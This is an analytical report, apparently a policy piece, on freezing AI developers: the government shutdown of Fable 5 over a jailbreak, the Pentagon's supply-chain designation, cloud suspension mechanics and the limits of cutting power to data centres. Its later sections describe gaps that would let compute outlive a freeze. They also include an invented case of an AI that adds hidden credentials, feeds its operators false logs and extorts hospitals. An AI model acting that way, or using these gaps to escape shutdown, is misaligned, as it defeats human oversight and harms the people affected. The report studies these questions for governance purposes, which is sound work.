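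Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had received Amazon's report from Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research. Other cybersecurity experts wrote in an open letter that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report were not very dangerous. If a small, cheap model can write the same code, taking Fable 5 offline protects nobody from that code. But this evidence does not show that the safeguards were sound. Fable 5 differs only in those safeguards from Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Someone who gets a harmless request past the safeguards might later get a harmful one through.

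According to The Stack, four days before the shutdown became news, the head of AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, reported "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" of Fable 5. Such a jailbreak would unlock a wide range of forbidden tasks. Anthropic said that no tester had found one. Both statements could be true, because AISI had reported only progress.

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, an interested party. The directive gave no specifics, and Anthropic said the government had at first offered only verbal evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse than what the Amazon report described.

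### Nineteen days to get the models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend. The company wanted to show that it had already solved the problem, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency said its changes weren't good enough, according to the US official cited by Axios. Anthropic made further fixes, and the agency heads gradually approved them.

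Mythos 5 came back first, even though it has fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore it for a limited number of trusted users (Axios, *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*, 2026). These were over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Approving a list of known organisations is easier than approving access for hundreds of millions of people.

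The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms about a day later, on 1 July. Access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds was still being restored that day, according to GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, and "followed soon after", according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. As with the Canadian bank accounts, restoring access was quick once the government decided to allow it. Almost all of the 19 days were spent reaching that decision.

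One reason may be that nobody had agreed what a good enough fix would look like. Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no common standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and it has since proposed one. The standard would score jailbreaks on how much new ability they provide, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how easily others could find them. A government could use a scale like this to decide when to order a shutdown and to tell the company what would end it.

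Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic had trained to screen requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. SC Media UK reports that Fable 5 came back with nationality checks, but Anthropic mentioned none in its post and said the model was available to users globally.

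Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The department dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. These promises go well beyond fixing one bypass. Some may be good policy, but a freeze with no end date gives officials a lot of bargaining power over a company that is losing customers every day.

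### The Pentagon's slower measure

The earlier dispute was over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The formal notice followed on 4 March and took effect immediately, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

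The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Because the designation restricted only one group of buyers, it could reduce Anthropic's income but did not stop the company from selling to ordinary customers, renting compute or training models.

The ban took months to work even within the Pentagon. The department required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The military also used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that by 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had told CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". A customer that depends on a model may need time to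 replace it, even if the customer itself imposed the ban.

Anthropic told the courts that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The designation may have cost the company a lot of business, but it did not cripple it.

The litigation has produced two opposite results because the Pentagon relied on two separate laws. In California, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in August that one designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and permanently blocked it. She also found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

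Anthropic challenged the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in the federal appeals court in Washington. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that on 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" but gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict.

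The same court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing military work. Despite the company's victory in California, contractors therefore still have to check their defence work for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises.

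On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending on 20 November, more than eight months after the designation took effect.

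## How does a cloud provider cut off a customer, and how long does it take?

In June, Amazon withdrew two Claude models from its own platform at Anthropic's request. To stop a training run, a cloud provider would instead have to act on the machines the AI company rents, perhaps against the company's wishes. It can probably do this within minutes, but giving the machines back takes hours.

In the best-documented case, Google Cloud mistakenly suspended Railway, a company that hosts other businesses' software, in May 2026. Google restored access to the account nine minutes after the stated time of the suspension, but Railway's machines took another three hours to start recovering.

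Suspension is one of several actions a provider can take, which the table lists from mildest to harshest. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a partly trained model, from which training can resume.

| Action | What keeps running | Data and checkpoints | Can the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower a quota | Everything already running | Unaffected | Yes |
| Block new machines | Everything already running | Unaffected | Yes |
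| Revoke credentials | The machines, and for a time some logged-in users | Kept, but the customer loses access | Yes |
| Stop running machines | Storage | Safe on separate storage; at risk on a machine's own disks | Mostly, but someone has to restart the machines |
| Isolate the network | The machines, though perhaps not the work on them | Kept, but out of reach from outside | Yes |
| Suspend the account | Depends on the provider | Kept for a limited time | Yes, until the provider deletes the data |
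| Delete the account | Nothing | Destroyed, sometimes after a recovery period | Not after that period |

### Actions that leave a training run going

Google Cloud usually refuses requests that exceed a customer's quota, and the task fails. Lowering a quota does not seem to take away what the customer already has. In a March 2026 post on a Google forum, *Multiple service quotas suddenly and drastically reduced*, a customer complained that its quota for one type of disk had fallen from 80 terabytes to 250 gigabytes when it was already using 521 gigabytes. The customer said it could not add more storage but did not mention losing any. Google has not confirmed this account.

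So if a provider cut an AI company's accelerator quota to zero on the Friday evening, the training run would probably continue. The provider might also have to cut quotas in several places. For example, Google generally applies quotas separately to each "project", a container for related machines and data.

Blocking new machines has much the same effect. The company could not move its work to new machines at the same provider or replace the ones that break. Hardware in large clusters fails fairly often, so a long block might eventually slow the run but would not stop it that night.

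Credentials are the passwords, keys and permissions that let people and programs use an account. Removing someone's permission typically takes effect in two minutes but can take seven minutes or more, according to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*. If the person has access through a group, it can take hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS) says temporary credentials on its cloud last one hour by default, and customers can extend this to 12 hours. An administrator can cancel them early but also has to block new logins, because the cancellation doesn't apply to someone who logs in to the same role afterwards, according to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*.

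These delays apply to customers managing their own staff. A provider acting against a customer may have faster controls. But even an instant revocation might not stop training, because a training run can continue with nobody logged in. The run might fail later, when the software tries to save a checkpoint using a credential that no longer works.

### Stopping or isolating the machines

Stopping the machines ends the training run, and the company loses any progress made since the last checkpoint, which could be minutes or hours of work on thousands of accelerators. If it is safe enough to wait, the provider could let the run save a checkpoint first.

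Checkpoints on separate storage should survive a shutdown, but a company could lose its only recent checkpoint if it kept it on the fast built-in disks, called local SSDs, that some machines have. Google Cloud warns that machines with these disks cannot be restarted after a billing shutdown.

Isolating the network means blocking traffic while leaving the machines on. If the provider blocks only traffic to and from the internet, the public loses access to the model, but training can continue on data already inside the cluster. To stop training, the provider also has to block traffic between the machines, which constantly exchange results during a large run. Isolation preserves the contents of the machines' memory, which might help investigators.

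### What suspension means at each provider

An order to "suspend the account" could have different results at the three largest cloud providers.

When Google suspends a project, it shuts down the work in progress and locks users out, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*. Suspending a billing account goes further and suspends every resource attached to it. Disabling one person's Google account may not stop a project, because the project keeps running if it has another active owner. A regulator who named only the company's chief engineer could therefore leave the company's machines running.

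When Amazon suspends an account, the customer may be locked out while its machines keep running. David C wrote in an older answer to *do aws still charge if your account is suspended*, on Amazon's support forum, that commands to a suspended account fail but Amazon does not immediately terminate running machines. If that is still true, a training run could continue after the suspension, and the customer would be unable to stop it. Suspension does help investigators, because customers cannot delete anything in a suspended account, according to AWS.

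Microsoft does almost the reverse. When it disables a subscription, it shuts down the virtual machines and makes storage read-only, according to a 2024 version of its *Azure subscription states*. But the customer can still retrieve and delete resources. A company with a disabled subscription might be able to copy its model to another provider or destroy evidence.

These normal procedures are mostly for unpaid bills and broken rules, and a provider could presumably do something different in an emergency. The order would need to require the provider to stop specific machines, keep the data, and prevent the company from copying or deleting it.

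None of the three providers appears to publish how long a suspension takes. The closest figure is for customers who close their own accounts. AWS warns them that closure can take several hours to complete across all its regions and services. It also lets a company with many linked accounts close only 10% of them in any 30 days, or ten accounts if that is more. A company that wanted to cooperate would do better to stop its machines directly than to close its accounts.

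### When a freeze turns into deletion

Providers eventually delete a suspended customer's data. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and fully deletes it about 30 days later, though it removes some stored data much sooner. Amazon closes a suspended account after 30 days unless the customer gets it reinstated. It deletes the contents 60 days after closure according to one of its support pages, and 90 days after according to another. Microsoft waits between one and 90 days before deleting data, depending on the type of subscription.

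The UK's freeze of Landsbanki lasted eight months. If an AI company's Amazon account were frozen for that long and Amazon followed its usual schedule, it would delete the data about halfway through. Trained models could be lost without anyone deciding to destroy them. To prevent this, an authority would have to tell the provider to turn off automatic deletion.

In 2024 Google's software automatically deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with $124 billion under management. Google's staff had left a setting blank when they configured the private cloud, so the software gave it a fixed term with automatic deletion at the end, according to Google's explanation quoted by The Stack. UniSuper had copies in two of Google's regions, but the deletion covered both. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that a backup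 with another company saved the data.

An appeal to Google could not have restored UniSuper's cloud environment, because it had been deleted. An AI company would be in the same position if the only copies of its models were in the deleted account.

A provider can reduce the damage by warning the customer. Amazon warned the social network Parler before removing it from its cloud in January 2021. Google Cloud says it notifies customers of abuse and expects them to fix it promptly. A warning gives an ordinary customer time to save its data and find another host. In a safety emergency, an AI company could use that time to copy the dangerous model elsewhere, so the authority may have to act without warning and take responsibility for preserving the data.

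### Spending alerts and spending limits

A provider could also try to restrain an AI company by limiting its spending. But most cloud budgets only produce alerts. The customer sets an amount, and when spending approaches or passes it, the provider emails the customer and leaves the machines running.

A hard spending limit blocks further use, but the provider has to know how much the customer has spent. On Google's cloud, a customer's actual costs are usually available within a day, but sometimes take longer. At Anthropic's second-quarter spending rate of roughly $60 million a day across all suppliers, a limit that took effect a day late could let through that much more computing.

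Google reduced this delay for AI services in July 2026 by introducing spend caps that take effect within minutes (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). The caps use an estimate based on list prices, so Google does not have to wait for the final bill. When spending passes the cap, Google blocks new requests but finishes those already in progress.

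Google Cloud's spend caps would be little use against a training run. Each cap covers one service in one project, according to *Manage spend cap budgets*. Only four services can be capped, and they include Google's Gemini models but not ordinary virtual machines. Machines and storage already in use stay on and continue to cost money. The customer can also lift the cap, or move the project to another billing account, which removes the cap automatically. Google designed the caps to protect customers from surprise bills, so it makes sense that customers control them.

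A customer who wants a harsher limit can write a program that disconnects a project from its billing account once the project exceeds its budget. This stops every service in the project, according to Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications*, but only after Google's delayed cost figures arrive. Google could presumably disconnect a project too. Some resources may be lost while billing is off, so disconnecting a project is a riskier way to stop its machines than turning them off.

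Spending is also a poor measure of how much computing a company does, since one with fixed commitments owes the same whether or not it uses its machines. An authority that wanted to limit training could instead cap machine-hours, which providers already record.

### Railway, 19 May 2026

Railway runs websites, databases and other software for about three million users. It spends around $2 million a month with Google, according to The Stack, and also uses Amazon's cloud and its own hardware. Two Railway employees published a detailed timeline of the suspension (Khanduri and De Arkland, *Incident Report*, 2026). All times are in UTC.

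| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures and alerts its engineers |
| 22:11 | The control panel shows errors, and users cannot log in |
| 22:19 | Engineers find that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:20 | Stated time of the suspension |
| 22:22 | Railway files an urgent request and contacts its account manager at Google |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but machines and disks remain unavailable |
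| 22:35 | Software on Amazon's cloud and Railway's own hardware starts to become unreachable |
| 23:09 | The first disk comes back |
| 23:54 | All disks are back, but the network is still down |
| 01:30 | Machines begin to recover |
| 01:38 | User traffic starts flowing again |
| 02:47 | GitHub begins limiting requests from Railway, which blocks some logins |
| 04:00 | Railway confirms that its main services work, while others are still recovering |
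| 06:14 | Railway moves from repairing to monitoring |
| 07:58 | Railway closes the incident |

The first alarm came ten minutes before the stated suspension time of 22:20, and the engineers identified the suspension as the cause one minute before that time. Khanduri and De Arkland do not explain the discrepancy. The stated time may be rounded or mistaken, or Google may have begun shutting down services before it changed the account's official status. Either way, we can't calculate exactly how long the suspension took to take effect. It lasted nine minutes by the stated times, or about 19 if it caused the first alarm.

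It is also unclear how quickly Google responded. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Railway said Google took nearly an hour to engage, but Railway's timeline shows that Google restored the account seven minutes after the urgent request.

#### How the failure spread beyond Google

Google had no control over Railway's machines at Amazon or in Railway's own data centres. Those machines kept running throughout, but they became unreachable because of how Railway routed its traffic.

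When someone visits a website hosted by Railway, the request first reaches a computer called an edge proxy. The proxy looks up which machine runs that website in a routing table, a list of services and their locations. The table comes from Railway's network control plane, which the company had put on Google Cloud.

Each proxy kept a temporary copy of the table, so visitors could still reach the machines outside Google at first. The copies began to expire at 22:35. The proxies could not get new ones, so they returned "not found" errors for websites that were still running. Railway had redundant network connections between the three sets of machines, but these didn't help because the proxies couldn't route traffic without the table.

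Something similar could happen to an AI company. If it kept its login system or routing software with one provider, suspending that account might cut customers off from models running elsewhere. A training run on the other machines might continue, since it does not depend on customer access. An authority could therefore see the company's public service go down and wrongly conclude that all its computing had stopped.

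Railway's users also could not retrieve their database backups during the shutdown, because the control panel and API were offline, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*.

#### Why Google suspended the account

Khanduri and De Arkland wrote that Google suspended Railway incorrectly, as part of an automated action against many accounts, and did not contact individual customers first. TechRadar reported that Google had detected a surge in abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had previously warned the affected users. The two versions conflict if Railway was among those warned. Railway runs other people's software, so one of its users could have made Google suspect abuse, but neither company is known to have said so.

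Google's automated sweep was a fast, screened freeze, and it affected a company that spends millions of dollars a year with Google.

Google had tried to prevent such mistakes years earlier. In 2018 it suspended a customer that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and threatened to delete the project unless the customer resolved the problem within three business days. According to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018), Google then promised to stop automatically suspending established customers over suspected fraud if they paid offline. It would delay suspension for those who paid online, and a second person would review other cases before suspension. It is unclear whether the promise still applied in 2026 or would have covered Railway.

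A second reviewer is a sensible safeguard even in an emergency. The review might add a few minutes, but it could prevent an eight-hour shutdown of the wrong company.

### Why release takes longer than suspension

A provider suspends an account by changing the account's status, and the provider's systems then stop everything attached to it. The order in which things stop hardly matters, but engineers have to restart them in the right order, because a machine cannot do much without its disks and network, and the customer's software needs all three.

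Restoring access to Railway's account did not restore its disks, machines or network, which each needed separate work. All the disks were back within 85 minutes, but the machines did not start recovering until three hours after Google reopened the account. Railway's main services took five and a half hours to recover. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting for Google to confirm whether the delay in the middle of the recovery was on its side.

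The recovery caused further problems. Railway had a backlog of software updates from its users and paused them to avoid overloading its systems. Its temporary data stores were empty, so its servers sent GitHub a burst of requests, and GitHub started refusing some of them. An AI company could face a similar rush when millions of users try to reconnect at once.

Providers' documentation describes similar delays. After a billing shutdown at Google, customers may have to restart some machines by hand. Clusters managed with Kubernetes, a common program for running software across many machines, can take up to an hour to recover. Amazon can take up to 24 hours to reactivate an account after the customer pays.

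Customers may wait much longer for the decision to lift a suspension. Google's appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, according to *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* (ErikaB, 2026), a guide by one of Google's community managers. Sending a second appeal can move the customer further back in the queue. Railway avoided this wait, probably because it was a large customer with an account manager to call and because the suspension was a plain mistake.

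A frozen AI company would also be large enough to reach an account manager at the cloud provider by phone. But if a regulator had ordered the freeze, the account manager could not lift it until the company persuaded the regulator to allow it.

### Reserved AI clusters

A large AI company usually reserves thousands of accelerators for months or years to train its models, rather than renting them by the hour from a shared pool. This changes what the provider can do.

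The mildest action, lowering a customer's quota, may have no effect. Nebius, a cloud company that specialises in AI, says it does not count reserved accelerators towards its ordinary accelerator quotas, so lowering one would not affect a reserved cluster.

The customer may also run more of the software itself. On an ordinary cloud account, the provider's control plane starts and stops each virtual machine. On a reserved cluster, the provider may hand over whole physical machines, and the customer may install its own scheduler, the program that decides which job runs on which machine. If the customer also manages its own logins, revoking its cloud credentials would not necessarily lock its engineers out. The provider would have to use its control over the network, power or hardware to stop them.

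The provider might not know which machines to stop, because it normally cannot read the customer's code or data. If a company trains a model on part of its cluster and serves customers on the rest, the provider could make a good guess about which part is which, but the company's scheduler might move jobs between them during the day. Unless the company helps, the safest way to stop the training might be to stop the whole cluster. Providers that run the scheduler for the customer would probably know more.

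When a reserved cluster serves only one company, though, the provider can turn it off without disturbing other customers, which is a big advantage for the authority. Anthropic leases the whole of Colossus 1, for example, so SpaceX would not have to separate Anthropic's machines from anyone else's.

Restarting could take longer than it did at Railway. A large training run needs thousands of machines to work together, and one faulty machine can hold up the rest, so engineers would have to test the machines before resuming from a checkpoint. No provider is known to have shut down a large AI cluster against its customer's will. My best guess is that turning one off would take minutes once the provider had identified the machines, and that restarting training would take between several hours and a few days.

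## What would a freeze fail to stop?

On 29 May 2025 the US government sanctioned Funnull Technology and its administrator, Liu Lizhi. Funnull, based in the Philippines, allegedly rented infrastructure from large cloud providers and resold it to scammers. US companies generally may not do business with a sanctioned person, but Liu still had accounts at several of them on 3 July, five weeks later, according to the computer-crime news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

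Connecting some of these accounts to Liu was not hard. The Treasury had published Liu's date of birth and nicknames. A LinkedIn profile showed the same birthday, and accounts at PayPal and GitHub used the same nicknames. Silent Push's *Numerous Western Companies May Still Need to Ban FUNNULL Admin Accounts* lists 15 services where the security firm found accounts, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

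The companies responded in different ways:

- **LinkedIn** removed the profile within hours of a request for comment. It said it does not provide paid products to sanctioned people, but would not say whether Liu's account was a paid one.
- **Meta** removed Liu's Facebook account, pages and groups for breaking its own policies. It argued that sanctions do not always forbid a person from having a presence on its platform.
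- **GitHub** said it locks sanctioned users' accounts instead of removing them. Liu's 146 code repositories stayed public, in line with its policy of restricting users no more than the law requires.
- **PayPal** replied four days later with a general statement about fighting financial crime.
- **Google** seems to have closed Liu's YouTube channel in mid-June, before the story appeared, though Silent Push still found accounts on other Google services.
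- **X** still hosted an account that had not posted in years.

An unused free profile does little harm, and leaving it up may not be illegal, but a working payment account is more serious. Silent Push had also criticised Amazon and Microsoft for being slow to cut ties with Funnull itself. Zach Edwards, a researcher at Silent Push, said Funnull was still operating in July and was making its infrastructure harder to track.

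Mark Rasch, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told KrebsOnSecurity that banks have mature systems for checking sanctions lists and closing accounts. He said technology companies often do this less well, especially for services anyone can join with a click, and that the companies face legal risk only to the extent that OFAC is willing to enforce the rules. In 2022, Canadian banks found the protesters' accounts with systems they already used for sanctions, which supports his point.

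A cloud provider would probably find an AI company's main account at once, because it sends the company large bills and knows whom to call. The Funnull case is a better guide to what would happen to the company's smaller accounts, such as one that a research team opened with another provider and forgot.

### Why some accounts escape

Silent Push could not confirm all of its leads because Lizhi Liu is a common name. It traced one simple password to several people with that name, some of whom were clearly not the administrator. The firm dropped the lead, although it thought this probably meant missing a few of the administrator's accounts. Any provider searching for a frozen customer's accounts would face the same choice between missing some and including other people's.

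An AI company usually has a more distinctive name, but some of its accounts may be under other names. An employee may have opened an account for an experiment, or a company that the AI company acquired may still use an old one. Customer identity checks would catch some of these accounts.

A freeze could also miss machines that an AI company rents through a reseller. The cloud provider's records show the reseller's name and payments, and the reseller may be the only one who knows who uses the machines, so the provider could search its records in good faith and not find the AI company. If the provider learned of the connection, it could cut off the reseller, but that would also cut off the reseller's other customers. Google's suspension of Railway, for example, took down the websites of Railway's users.

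OFAC's 50 percent rule blocks companies that are at least half owned by sanctioned persons, and it applies at each level of ownership. Suppose a sanctioned AI company owns half of a holding company, which owns half of a data-centre company. The rule blocks the holding company and therefore the data-centre company too, even though the AI company's economic share of the data-centre company is only a quarter.

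If the AI company owned 40% of the holding company instead, and no other sanctioned person had a share, the rule would block neither firm. This would be true even if the AI company chose all the directors, because the rule is based on ownership, not control. OFAC could still designate either firm by name, but it would first have to know that the firm mattered.

A US freeze binds US companies, but some of the company's providers may be abroad, and a foreign provider outside US jurisdiction has no duty to obey until its own government acts. The leading developers are looking for more foreign capacity. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic has explored sites of roughly 20 to 30 megawatts (MW) in the UK and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI has looked at small Nordic sites. Their reasons seem commercial, since they need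 capacity now and can serve customers from several small sites at once. Even so, a regulator would have more suppliers and governments to contact.

Other organisations may also hold copies of the model. A developer may be unable to switch off a copy it has licensed to a customer to run privately. If it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who downloaded them can keep using them. A freeze on the developer would stop it from improving the model but would not affect these copies.

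### Who owns the machines

A freeze on cloud accounts reaches only the compute that a company rents. According to *AI Chip Users Documentation* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all of their capacity from cloud partners. Most other leading developers belong to companies that own large numbers of chips.

| Developer | Who owns most of its compute | Could an outside supplier stop most of it? |
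|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Yes, if several suppliers act |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google, with SpaceX a newer supplier | Yes, if several suppliers act |
| Google DeepMind | Presumably its parent, Google | No |
| Meta's AI labs | Presumably Meta, which also rents some | No |
| xAI | xAI itself, until SpaceX bought it | No |

A regulator could order Google to suspend Google DeepMind, but the target would then be carrying out its own freeze. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX runs its own AI lab and also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it could be the target of one freeze and the firm that carries out another.

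Ownership of AI chips has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator would therefore have fewer companies to contact, but the most important ones include developers it might one day want to freeze.

A freeze that missed even a small share of a company's compute could still leave it with a lot. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's data centres had capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia accelerator. If a freeze stopped 95% of that, the remaining 5% would equal about 85,000 H100s, enough for a large training run.

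The share of compute that AI companies rent may also fall. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's AI chips in 2026. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* reports that Anthropic is also putting $3.4 billion into gas turbines at new sites. Even if Anthropic owned the chips, the partners that are to run some of its data centres could still disconnect the racks. A freeze would be hardest to enforce against a company that owns its chips, runs its own data centres and refuses to stop.

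### Six steps, ending with the power supply

An authority facing such a company would have to act on the site's network or electricity. In an October 2026 paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues studied how this might work in the United States. They considered an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, but many of the obstacles would be the same if the operators were in control and refused to obey. They list six steps, from mildest to most drastic, and give a reason each might fail.

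| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | The developer, or the firm using its model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
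| 4. Shut down the site | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is unreachable or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect its network | Network companies, internet exchanges and the operator of a shared building | One missed connection could be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut its grid power | The electricity supplier, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses compute abroad |

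Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. It matters only if every earlier step has failed. Colgan and colleagues think those steps could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or because people can't agree quickly enough that there is an emergency. A capable AI system could try to cause all of these failures by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. With a disobedient company, the main concerns would be unwillingness to act and slow agreement.

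An invented case illustrates the problem. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the system gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and starts extracting payments from them. It creates extra credentials for itself and gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer cannot stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted system or the machines.

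Colgan and colleagues conclude that in such a case "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly" cut the power within the law. They list five ways an order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. They consider a court order the realistic route if the private firms won't act, and see cutting grid power as a weak last resort.

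US electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away, as Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI system could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues add that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

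This finding applies to lawful action in a moderately dangerous situation. The paper accepts that officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a catastrophe. It also covers only sites that serve models. A regulator would probably know the address of a company's main training centre, so it could skip the search, but it would still need the legal power to cut the electricity, and the cut would have to work.

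Finding smaller sites may remain difficult. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, has drafted rules that would require the owners and operators of large computing sites to register. The threshold is 50 MW for a site on a high-voltage connection, according to Wharton's (2026) presentation, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*. The 20 to 30 MW sites that OpenAI and Anthropic have been looking for would fall below that threshold.

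### What happened when Virginia's data centres left the grid

An accident in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026 gave some idea of how data centres might respond to a power cut. At 7:56 am, a conductor pulled loose from a high-voltage line. The grid's protective equipment worked as designed and isolated each fault within two or three cycles of the current, at most a twentieth of a second.

Data centres in the area nevertheless disconnected from the grid and switched to their own generators. The first group had been drawing 2,970 MW. Losing that demand raised the grid's voltage, and about a minute later a second group, drawing 1,099 MW, disconnected too. PJM, which runs the grid across much of the eastern United States, put the total at about 3,800 MW, somewhat less than the sum of the two groups. It was the largest such event PJM had seen. Two earlier ones, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved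 about 1,500 MW each.

The data centres switched to backup power automatically, because their protective equipment is set to do so when it detects abnormal voltage. The equipment would probably do the same if an authority cut the supply on purpose. An electricity supplier could therefore carry out a shutdown order correctly and see the site's demand fall to zero while the accelerators inside kept running.

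The customers in the Virginia event moved back to the grid within 30 minutes, so the event does not show how long they could have run without it. The affected area also handles a large share of the world's internet traffic, and many of its data centres may do little AI training. Operators may provide less backup for accelerators than for ordinary servers.

Backup power could plausibly keep a data centre running for a day or longer, but a regulator could not be sure whether it would. A small data centre in Virginia ran on diesel generators for 24 hours after its gas turbines failed, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. But a large site in Abilene, Texas, part of OpenAI's Stargate project, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

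The federal government already has a power to move data centres off the grid, but it would be no help in a freeze because it keeps them running. In 2026 the Energy Department issued emergency orders that let grid operators make large users switch to their own generators during shortages, which frees up electricity for other people. In early July the grid operator PJM warned data centres to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* reports that by late July neither PJM nor Southwest Power Pool, another operator with this permission, had used it.

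A sudden cut could also affect people far from the site. In July, demand on PJM's grid fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW in about a minute, and its operators took nine minutes to bring the imbalance back within limits. According to a Reuters report that Hoplamazian cites, the voltage disturbances reached as far as Chicago. An authority that wanted to cut off several large sites would need to involve the grid operator and perhaps disconnect the sites in stages.

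### Sites that make their own electricity

Some data centres will not depend on the grid. Axios cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of plans for 59 data centres with their own power supply, with a combined capacity of about 90 gigawatts (GW). *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, puts planned gas power for data centres at 177 GW.

Both figures are for planned projects, many of which may never be built as announced. The energy investor Jigar Shah told Axios that he expects much of the off-grid capacity not to materialise. A site with its own generators may also still need the grid. A stricter count by the firm Occam Edge found only 12 projects where on-site power is the main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity.

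Some of the most important sites have generated their own power. Colossus 1, which Anthropic leases, ran on mobile gas turbines before it connected to the grid. Colossus 2, whose compute SpaceX sells to Google, also uses turbines. To cut the power at a site like this, an authority might have to stop its gas supply as well as its grid electricity, which would involve another supplier and possibly another regulator.

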